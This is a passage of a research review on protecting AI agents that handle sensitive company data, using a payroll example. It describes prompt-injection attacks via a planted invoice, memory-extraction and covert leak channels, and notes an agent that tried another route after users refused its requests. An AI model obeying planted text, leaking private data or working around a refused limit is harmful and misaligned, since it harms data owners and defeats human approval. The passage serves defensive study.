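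Buckley and Schroeder de Witt measured the effect of more precise records in 351 simulated cases, without using a language model. The agent could complete the task safely in 208 cases, a weak rule would allow a violation in 48, and the system should refuse in the remaining 95.

| Whose permissions the system checks | Safe tasks wrongly refused, of 208 | Violations allowed, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person asking | 0 | 48 |
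| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 | 0 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 | 0 |

A live database may not record who wrote each value, so a company might have to check everyone allowed to edit the table. In these cases, that meant refusing about one safe task in six. The researchers also ran Conflux on AgentDojo, but only on tasks that read data, so those runs don't show how well it blocks harmful actions or how much useful work it prevents.

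The proof doesn't cover messages. Conflux treats a message as a disclosure of information, and separate rules on visibility and consent determine whether the agent may send it. Those rules would have to cover whether the assistant may include the team's overtime total in its reply to the agency.

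## What happens when the agent remembers or shares what it read?

Suppose the payroll manager lets her assistant tell the temp agency how many overtime hours her team worked. The assistant saves the team's figures in its notes so it can answer the same question next month. The database checked her permission before it released the rows, but no software checks it again when the assistant opens its notes. If she moves to another department, the notes still hold her old team's pay. If a clerk corrects a wrong entry in the database, the notes keep the error. And if all the company's managers share one assistant and its memory, her team's figures may appear in an answer to another manager.

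Memory therefore undoes part of the benefit of leaving data at its source. The agent's notes are a copy, with the same stale permissions and content as a copied search index. They start out much smaller than a nightly export of the payroll table but grow with every question. They are also harder to clean up, because the agent chose what to save and how to word it. Companies accept this because an assistant without memory would repeat every query and ask its user the same things each morning.

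### Where the results end up

The manager's overtime question could leave data in at least five places:

| Place | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| Context | The eight names and amounts, until the session ends |
| Memory store | A note or summary the model wrote, and an embedding (a list of numbers that lets software search the note by meaning) |
| Caches | Saved query results, and the model's stored computations on text it has already processed |
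| Logs and backups | The query, the returned rows and old versions of notes |
| Other agents | Anything the assistant included in a message or a delegated task |

The payroll database controls none of these. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks that use carefully worded questions to make an agent reveal other users' memory records.

### Storing results without showing them to the planner

*SPA*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that keeps results between requests but never shows them to the planning model. In its main example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details. An attacker has put a false bank account and a planted instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planning model reads the stored invoice, it may obey the instruction, and even if it doesn't, it may still send the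 payment to the false account.

Like CaMeL, SPA writes its whole plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: fetching a stored result, calling a tool, having a quarantined model read some text, showing something to the user, branching, and looping. Software then computes the security label of every value the plan would produce. If the plan would send a value to a tool that isn't allowed to receive it, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't let the model revise it, because a model that could keep trying might eventually get an unsafe plan accepted.

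After running an accepted plan, SPA saves each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. The description gives the data's format, what the result means, why the agent needed it and which request produced it. The planning model wrote the meaning and purpose before any tool ran, so text in the invoice can't influence them. On Tuesday, the planning model sees only that a stored result contains Acme's invoice details. It can write a step that fetches them, but they keep their "untrusted" label. SPA therefore won't use the account number for a payment, even if the invoice is genuine.

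The researchers tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on their extension of it, AgentDojo-MQ. AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't test memory. For AgentDojo-MQ, they split each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests, with later requests needing results from earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, then the attack success rate.

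| Version of SPA | AgentDojo | AgentDojo-MQ |
|---|---|---|
| Label checks on | 29.0 / 0.0 | 35.3 / 0.2 |
| Label checks off | 53.0 / 0.4 | 62.5 / 0.3 |
| Label checks off, planner sees stored values | not tested | 65.9 / 0.6 |

Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded even with the label checks off. On AgentDojo, four of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks. Turning the checks on stopped all four, but the agent then completed 24 percentage points fewer tasks. Most of the protection must have come from something else, probably from the agent planning before it read any outside text. How much the fixed plan contributed is uncertain, because these tests compared SPA only with other versions of itself. An ordinary agent on the same model might also have resisted many of the attacks.

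In these results, the benefits of the label checks look too small to justify their drawbacks, but the tests hardly cover the case the checks are designed for. As with CaMeL, a fixed plan alone doesn't stop a false value from being used in a step already in the plan. In the invoice example, only the label stops it. The paper acknowledges that AgentDojo's attack is a weak test of text that stays in memory until a later request. The 0.6% in the last row is therefore also less reassuring than it looks.

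The memory worked fairly well. When a request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan fetched it 95.4% of the time with the checks off and 89.9% with them on. The drop in completed tasks came mainly from plans that passed outside data to a tool that required trusted data, which many ordinary tasks have to do. The paper suggests labelling individual fields, or letting someone check and approve a particular value.

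### Cached answers and the columns behind them

Agents that work for different departments may also share saved results to avoid repeating slow queries. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) gives an example in which a finance agent uses customers' incomes and purchases to pick out 12,400 "high-value customers" and saves the list. The marketing agent isn't allowed to read incomes, but when it asks for high-value customers, it gets the list from shared memory. A filter that inspects the content finds nothing wrong because the list contains no incomes.

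Their system saves each result with its lineage, a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. Let *S*(*a*) be the sensitive columns behind a saved result *a*, and let *P*(*d*) be the columns that department *d* may read. The memory returns the result only if

*S*(*a*) ⊆ *P*(*d*)

An agent can reuse a saved result only if its department has permission for every sensitive column used to produce that result. The system checks the newest saved result first, then older ones. If none meets this condition, the agent runs a new query under its own department's permissions.

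In simulations, a shared memory without this check gave departments results they could not have computed themselves in 18.8% of cases on a small invented database and 25.5% on the tables of the TPC-H benchmark. With the check, the rate was zero, which follows from the design as long as the lineage is complete. The check also reduced the share of requests that memory could answer from about 96% to 82%. The leak rates depend on the mix of requests that Sangaraju and Vissa chose, so they don't predict the rates at a real company.

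The check can miss leaks when the lineage is incomplete. When the simulation recorded half of the columns behind each result, 16.3% of results still leaked on the invented database and 10.3% on TPC-H. The leaks stopped when it recorded 75% of the columns on the invented database and 90% on TPC-H. A program can extract the columns from the text of an SQL query, so the agent doesn't have to report them. Sangaraju and Vissa tried this with a real agent and four departments, and no sensitive data leaked. But the trial had only nine exchanges, and the check blocked a saved result in just two of them.

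Sangaraju and Vissa's extraction program can miss columns that a query reaches through a database view or a stored procedure. They say that when extraction fails, the system treats the result as fully sensitive, so it errs toward blocking. That works only if the program detects the failure. If it records a harmless-looking view name and misses the income column behind it, the result will look safe.

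The rule also works on columns, so it would let one manager's saved salaries reach another manager, even though each may read the payroll table's salary column only for her own team. If the company starts to treat overtime as sensitive, results saved earlier keep their old tags until the system recalculates them. Two departments can also still pool results that were each safe to release, much as an employee can subtract one permitted total from another.

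### The agent's record of its user

An agent's memory also grows from conversation, which database checks don't cover. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated how much an ordinary assistant's record reveals about its user over time. They used 300 profiles from a US Census Bureau survey, each with 24 attributes such as age, income, citizenship and disability. Claude Sonnet 5 played each person through 80 sessions with a support agent. They ran the simulation with each of four models as the agent: two versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

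The agent's model wrote a summary after every session. In one condition the agent could read the earlier summaries during the conversation, and in the other it couldn't. After every fifth session, the same model tried to infer all 24 attributes from the accumulated summaries. Since both conditions kept a full record, any difference between the records came from how the agent's use of memory changed the conversation. The agent had no instruction to collect personal details.

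With all four models, the records from later sessions revealed more when the agent had used its memory, and the gap generally widened over time. In early sessions, memory sometimes reduced what the records revealed, because sessions with memory were shorter and users wrote less. Memory also improved the answers, so a company can't simply treat it as a fault.

Kaneko and colleagues traced the gap to a loop in which remembered details draw out new ones. For example, a user mentions changing shifts in one conversation. In a later session the agent assumes that she works shifts, she confirms it and adds a detail, and the next summary records both. The disclosure rates fit this explanation. Users stated a personal attribute in 21.2% of their opening messages with memory and 20.5% without. In later messages, after the agent had replied, the figures were 18.5% and 12.1%. With memory, 38.1% of the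 agent's replies brought up a detail from an earlier session.

To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers removed every mention of some attributes from the agent's replies for ten sessions. The model newly inferred 58 of every 1,000 of these attributes, compared with 96 of every 1,000 whose mentions the researchers left in. In conversations where users could speak freely, first disclosures fell 2.3 times as much as they would have if each mention had affected only the user's next message.

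Staying silent didn't reliably help. When the simulated users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 14 percentage points more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned towards "uninsured", which tended to expose people who had no insurance and mislabel people who did.

Simulated users may confirm things more readily than real ones. In a pilot, eight people were asked not to state their attributes, and the record revealed more new attributes about each of them when memory was on. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

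The best remedy was a short instruction telling the agent not to state, assume or ask about a personal attribute unless the user raised it. In tests on two of the models, it brought the amount revealed down to about the level seen without memory. The answers stayed as helpful and kept most of their continuity with earlier sessions. Anonymising the users' messages or the stored summaries lost much more of the benefit of memory. An instruction can correct an agent's habit of bringing up personal attributes unprompted, but it is a poor defence against planted text that tells the agent to ask personal questions.

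### Permissions passed between agents

An agent can also pass on what it read by giving part of a task to another agent. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that this creates an access problem that would remain even if nobody could trick a model with planted text. In the paper's example, a financial analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's value. One agent splits up the request, a second retrieves documents and a third writes the summary. The retrieval agent is allowed to read the main deal documents, but not a restricted workspace where a review committee keeps a memo about a possible liability.

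If the retrieval agent inherits all the analyst's rights, it has more access than its part of the job needs. If it uses its own broad account, it becomes another confused deputy. Tallam wants each handover to be explicit, recorded and limited to the task. Every step should require the analyst's permission, but that permission alone should not be enough, so an agent further down the chain can have fewer rights than she has. The analyst may be entitled to a partial answer, but a final summary that leaves out the memo and reads as complete would mislead her, just as the trimmed average gave the payroll manager a false company figure.

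Permissions may also change while the agents are working. Checking them only at the start is simple but misses later changes. Checking at every read catches them, though it may stop a task halfway. Checking before delivery keeps the result from someone who has lost access, but the agents may have done the work for nothing. Tallam treats the choice as a matter of policy and leans towards checking at every read.

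Many systems give agents tokens that soon expire, which limits what an agent can do after its permission is withdrawn. This works less well for agents than for people, because agents act faster. An agent that makes five requests a second could make 3,000 more requests if its token has ten minutes left. A token that expires after 20 uses would limit the agent to 20 requests, whatever its speed. Tallam cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin in which limits of this kind cut unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

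The paper also reports three failures on a commercial AI platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, a gateway failed to confine a user's session to a single workspace and gave it the user's wider access instead of refusing the request. In another, the software reported that it had confined a session when it hadn't. In the third, the platform accepted valid credentials from agent software without verifying that the software was genuine. Engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail. Three cases from one platform can't show how common such mistakes are, but similar ones are easy to imagine elsewhere, since programmers often prefer software that keeps working when something goes wrong.

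### Deleting what the agent has derived

Tallam also requires that a company be able to find every result that came from an improper access. Current agents are far from this. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that deletes or revokes data an agent has already written to its memory or an index. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, most work on forgetting only ranks old memories lower, so the right query can still retrieve them. Tools that let a user delete a memory remove the record she can see, but not the summaries and embeddings made from it. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found that mem0, an open-source memory system, even writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

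In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on small open models a piece of private information, let them work with it, and then tried to make them forget it while they were still running. Deleting the memory record made no difference. The information still came out in 86% to 100% of sessions, because it remained in the agent's answers, summaries and plans. Telling the model to forget worked better when the agent was asked ordinary questions, but at least one of six more probing questions recovered the information in every session tested.

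Yao and colleagues also tested a control modelled on FIDES, and the information still leaked through free text. Their version checked only certain tool arguments, such as addresses, so this is a weak test of FIDES itself. But labels can't replace deletion, because they restrict where data may go without removing it from the agent.

Their own method returns the agent to a saved state from just before it received the information, then repeats the later steps without it. If the information arrived at step τ of *T*, the agent repeats *T* − τ + 1 steps, which is ten steps if it arrived at step 31 of 40. The method produced the same result as a complete restart in every test, with about a ninth of the recomputation. However, it can't recall an email the agent has already sent or work out what the user would have typed if the earlier conversation had gone differently.

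Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, encrypts memory that lasts beyond a session. Each memory's key depends on the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote that memory, so destroying one message's key makes the message unreadable, along with every summary, note and embedding derived from it, including copies in old backups. They tested this with an attacker who had stolen all the stored files and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera. When each item had an independent key, the attacker recovered 67, because the derived memories were still readable.

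Linera also destroys many memories that had nothing to do with the secret. If a user deletes a random share *p* of her messages, a memory written from *f* messages has about a (1 − *p*)ᶠ chance of surviving. Deleting 1% of messages would destroy about 4% of memories based on four messages, but 63% of those based on a hundred. The measured losses were 3.8% when the model wrote its notes from four messages at a time, and 73% when it summarised whole sessions and could also see earlier summaries. The model also answered better with smaller notes in these tests, so a company may lose little by using them. The model can rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages, with extra model calls.

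Deleting a message and everything derived from it doesn't remove what other messages imply. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test with 456 secrets that a reader could also work out from ordinary messages that never stated them. They deleted the message that disclosed each secret and everything derived from it. A model given the remaining relevant records could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. When a model then chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, 39% to 76% were still recoverable. The assistants answered far fewer questions about the secrets because their search missed some of the evidence, so a user who checked by asking the assistant could easily conclude that it had forgotten.

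For data that stays available at its source, an agent can avoid much of this by saving the query and discarding the answer. Sangaraju and Vissa's system already runs a new query when no saved result passes its check. If the payroll assistant reran its saved query every month, the database would check the manager's current permissions and return corrected figures, and the company would not have to search the assistant's notes for old overtime figures. The assistant would still have to keep a copy if the manager wanted to compare this month's figures with a version the database had since overwritten.

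## What gets past label tracking, and what does it cost?

When the payroll assistant reruns a saved query, the database checks the manager's current permissions, but the team's overtime figures then enter the assistant's context again. Security labels then have to limit where the figures go. Labels block ordinary work if they spread too widely and miss leaks if they spread too little. An outsider can also learn from what an agent does or doesn't do, even if no labelled text reaches him. People asked to approve exceptions may have stopped reading the requests.

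### Too many labels or too few

In an ordinary program, software can follow a number between variables. But a language model computes each new word from all the text in its context, and no line of code shows which parts mattered. Suppose the manager's assistant reads her team's overtime figures, then asks the temp agency for two people on Friday. The figures may have determined the number, or the manager may have mentioned it herself.

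FIDES cautiously gives everything the model writes the combined labels of everything the model has read. This catches every influence of the inputs on the output, but it also marks harmless text as sensitive, which researchers call over-tainting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

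Dividing the work among several agents helps somewhat. Gregory and colleagues simulated groups of agents working on 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or came from an agent already exposed to it. That share fell when they used more agents or gave all the sensitive tools to a few of them. For example, a company could let one agent read payroll and another handle mail. Routing everything through a central coordinator made things worse, because the coordinator picked up labels and passed them on. Using more agents also meant more connections to monitor, and labels kept spreading even in the best arrangement. The simulation didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how much real work would fail.

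The alternative is to drop labels from inputs that had no influence. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied model calls in open-source programs, where each call inserts several values into a prompt, and found that 12% to 14% of those values didn't affect the output. The cautious rule is therefore right about most values in a single call, and over-tainting becomes severe mainly when one call's output becomes input to the next.

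Values that had no influence are hard to identify. One method changes an input slightly and measures how the output responds. If the model gives its answer probability *p*, this measure shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, so it almost vanishes when the model is nearly certain, even if the input decided the answer. Another method removes an input to see whether the answer changes. If Dev's salary appears in both the payroll table and an email, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

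Sightline instead examines attention, the part of a model that carries information from one position in the text to another. Xu and colleagues proved that small changes to an input can't affect the output if no chain of attention connects the two. In practice, every input gets a little attention, and an input that gets very little can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, then sets its threshold to miss only a chosen share of real influences.

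With that share set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences in tests on four open models and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them, and no attack got past a rule against acting on untrusted data.

Sightline is the best published response to over-tainting, but the 1% is an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold. An attacker can look for text that influences the model without appearing to. It would suit a company that can tolerate an occasional miss, but payroll needs the cautious rule.

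### NeuroTaint's audit

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that looks for influences that simpler tracking misses. It analyzes an agent's log after a run to work out which outside sources influenced which sensitive actions. It keeps a record of where text came from even when the agent stores the text in memory and uses it in a later session.

For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint first checks the action's contents against earlier sources for a unique marker it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral. This step can detect that a web page made the agent choose a different tool, even when none of the page's text appears in the tool call.

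The researchers compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, a source was meant to influence a sensitive action.

| System | Influences found, of 200 | Influences missed | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 92 | 106 |

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench themselves, and on two older benchmarks the systems performed almost equally. Their version of FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks they used. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, which suggests a problem connecting FIDES to those frameworks.

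The test also seems to use a weaker FIDES than the published design. Cai and colleagues say that FIDES misses cases where a web page changes the agent's choice of tool. But in the original design, reading the page makes the whole context untrusted, and FIDES blocks any action that requires a trusted context, whatever text the action contains. The 106 false alarms are more believable, because cautious tracking flags actions that merely follow an untrusted source.

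NeuroTaint can't replace FIDES, because it examines the log after the agent has acted. It could show the payroll manager how her team's figures reached an outsider, but only after the email had gone out. Its main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the intended influences, partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sensitive action.

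### Leaks without a forbidden message

Labels restrict the text an agent sends, but its choices can also carry information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an agent that queries a quarantined model, then sends an outsider either 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so both messages pass a check on their contents. But planted text can make the quarantined model's answer depend on the user's private notes, so the outsider learns something about the notes from the number that arrives. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this by labelling values with the conditions that led to them, as SPA does.

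Refusals can leak information too. An outsider who can see which tool the software refused to run may learn whether the user has permission to use it.

An agent can also give away private data because it doesn't recognise that someone is asking for it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues demonstrated three such attacks without prompt injection. One presents the disclosure as ordinary shared work. In another, the agent writes nothing private, but what it leaves in place shows which of the attacker's guesses are right. The third puts the request and the disclosure in different channels.

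These attacks were tested on agents that held someone's sensitive records, such as a health diagnosis. One defence told the agent in its prompt to check who was asking, request the owner's consent and wait for a reply. Agents with this defence leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items under older attacks and 43.8% to 75.6% under the three new ones. The instructions applied when the agent received a request for information, but the model often failed to recognise such requests.

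The researchers' own defence, FlowSeal, labels each record with its owner. Software outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the recipient isn't on the owner's approved list and the agent has read protected records, a separate model compares the outgoing text with those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so an outsider can't use it to mislead the model. Across eight types of attack, including the three new ones, agents with FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of the items.

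The researchers also changed parts of FlowSeal to find out what each contributed. The table shows the results for the shared-work attack and for harmless requests.

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent instructions alone | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checking model replaced by automatic refusal | 1.3% | 0% |
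| Checking model replaced by automatic approval | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The 0% shows how much FlowSeal depends on the checking model. Once the agent has read a protected record, everything it writes inherits a label that bars its release to outsiders. In this test every recipient was unapproved and the owners ignored requests for consent, so only the checking model could release anything. FlowSeal formally guarantees that no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly returns "safe". Shim and colleagues report that paraphrases are the main thing it misses.

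FlowSeal's 72.4% on harmless requests is close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence, which leaked 13% to 55% of items under the new attacks. But none of these requests required private data. When owners were willing to consent, an agent using FlowSeal shared the records in only 32.7% of cases, against 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often. This would be a serious drawback for the payroll manager, who wants her assistant to tell the agency how many hours her team worked.

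Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES. They say it relies on the model to enforce its rules, but its designers describe software that checks the labels on every tool call. FIDES would probably have blocked the two attacks in which the agent writes private data where an outsider can read it. To stop the attack based on omissions, a company would have to treat a deletion on a shared page as a message to everyone who can see the page.

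### What counts as a leak?

These tests count different things. Cai and colleagues count any influence, even a harmless one, from an outside source on a sensitive action. Shim and colleagues count sensitive data that reaches someone without permission. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November, counts only what an injection reveals beyond what a genuine request could.

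In its main example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. The attacker gains nothing, because he could have got it by requesting a meeting. If the instruction also makes the assistant send a password reset code, that is a leak, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

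To make this precise, the paper compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and security checks but never obeys instructions in outside text. In simplified form, let *A*(*x*, *s*) be what the attacker sees after sending text *x* to the real agent when the private data is *s*, and let *R*(*x*, *s*) be the same for the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two possible values *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the private data,

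if *A*(*x*, *s*₁) ≠ *A*(*x*, *s*₂) for some *x*, then *R*(*y*, *s*₁) ≠ *R*(*y*, *s*₂) for some *y*

If an injection lets the attacker tell two values apart, some input to the reference agent must also let him do so. That input can differ from the injection. In Alice's case, it can be a meeting request. Nobody has to write a policy on what the agent may release, because the task sets the limit.

The definition is sometimes too permissive. Suppose a payroll assistant tells mortgage lenders whether the salary on an application is correct. A lender who enters one wrong figure learns only that it is wrong, but an injection might reveal the salary itself. The definition allows this because, for any two possible salaries, the lender could have told them apart by entering one of them. The paper's stricter version requires the replacement input to be chosen without knowing the salary, so the injection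 counts as a leak.

The paper gives computer-checked verdicts on 25 small model agents. It makes the worst-case assumption that the language model may treat any outside text as an instruction.

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Remove every tool an injection could use when the agent first reads outside text | Secure for any plan, if each injection makes only one tool call |
| Allow one message per task | Secure if the agent sends its own message before reading outside text; can leak otherwise |
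| Ask the user to approve the use of a tool | Leaks, because an injected call can use the approval first |
| Ask the user to approve the exact message | Secure as to content, but timing can reveal whether private data matches the approved message |
| Mark outside text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks unless the model always respects the marking |
| Quarantined model without labels | Leaks |
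| Quarantined model with CaMeL-style labels | Secure in the basic case, but also blocks the honest reply |

The first defence resembles FIDES's rule that a consequential action needs a trusted context. It prevents the payroll assistant from answering the agency's email, because the assistant must read the email before replying. The verdicts don't measure this loss of functionality, so a system that blocked every tool call would count as secure. The proof assumes that neither private data nor the software's refusals affect when the model obeys.

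The framework covers only agents that fix their plan before reading outside text. It therefore doesn't apply to an assistant that investigates a rise in overtime by choosing each query after seeing the previous answer. It would also permit some of the leaks that Shim and colleagues found. If the task lets an agent write about someone's health on a page that outsiders can read, the reference agent discloses the same information, so no injection has added anything. For payroll, a company needs a rule on what the task itself may disclose as well as a limit on what an injection can add.

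### Wrong labels and tired reviewers

Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on appropriate labels and correct policies. FlowSeal can take its labels from existing information, such as an email's sender or a document's access list, which saves work but copies any mistakes in those records. *APPA* accepts tools that nobody has labelled and prevents the model from granting itself permission, but its guarantee covers only the labels that exist.

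Users don't necessarily write better policies than administrators. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that rules participants wrote for an agent stopped fewer unwanted actions than asking users for approval as the agent worked. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled a decision in advance, and the rest required the agent to ask. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under these rules, users had approved 133. In this study, a rule of "never" for private data would have blocked every unwanted use of it without blocking any action the tasks required.

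Asking users for approval is common, even though it demands a lot of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found it in 15 of 21 systems and rated it the most tiring kind of control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent do everything without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent try another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

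Even an attentive person may lack the information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not appear in the action itself. If the payroll assistant asks to share the design team's pay total without this year's hires, the request looks harmless. Sharing that figure reveals the new designer's salary only if the recipient already has the full total.

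Better approval requests can help with some of this. Kim and colleagues designed FLOWSH, the command-line system described earlier, to let the user approve a command's actual file changes instead of guessing what the command will do. Kolluri and colleagues report that PRUDENTIA needs up to 1.9 times fewer requests than FIDES on AgentDojo, but they counted requests only on tasks the agent completed and assumed the user would approve every request.

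*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports designs that completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. The approvers were simulated, and the paper's model of fatigue is an assumption. It concludes that fewer requests help only if the remaining requests are the ones that matter. That seems right, since a manager who sees one request a week will still approve a leak if the request omits who will receive the data.

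### Comparing the costs

The table compares how much work the designs let agents finish. The percentages can't rank them because the models, tests and starting points differ.

| Design | Model and test | What the two figures compare | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | o1, AgentDojo | No protection / FIDES | 84% / 61% |
| PRUDENTIA | o3-mini, AgentDojo | Approval needed for every consequential action / PRUDENTIA, with nobody available to approve | 24% / 59% |
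| CaMeL | GPT-5.6-luna, AgentDojo | No protection / CaMeL | 74% / 57% |
| PACE | GPT-5.6-luna, AgentDojo | No protection / PACE | 74% / 72% |
| SPA | GPT-5.4-nano, AgentDojo | Label checks off / on | 53% / 29% |
| FLOWSH | 17 office tasks | User approves exceptions / nobody does | 88% / 59% |
| FlowSeal | DeepSeek-V3.2, harmless requests in privacy scenarios | Best prompt-based defence / FlowSeal | 76% / 72% |

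FIDES appears to lose 23 percentage points, but its comparison agent never had to ask for approval. PRUDENTIA's figures look better mainly because its comparison agent had to stop before every consequential action. SPA used a fixed plan even when its label checks were off, so its figures leave out any loss caused by the fixed plan. The CaMeL and PACE rows are the easiest to compare because one team ran both on the same model and test. But that team also designed PACE, and the test, AgentDojo, rarely requires an agent to change its plan.

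The drop in completed tasks also depends on the kind of work. When nobody approved exceptions, FLOWSH's completion rate fell by 29 percentage points on the office tasks but by only 6, from 68% to 62%, on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. A company would have to test a design on its own tasks to know how far its completion rate would fall.

Checking labels adds little delay by itself. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call, whereas asking another model to judge an input takes about 13 seconds. NeuroTaint audits each run after the agent has finished, which takes 0.25 seconds on average. During the shared-work attack, FlowSeal increased delay by 37% and model calls by 22%, because the agent kept rewriting messages that the software had blocked. The cost per run rose from about 9 to 11 cents. None of these figures includes the time an agent spends waiting for someone to answer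 an approval request, which could be hours if that person is a busy payroll manager.
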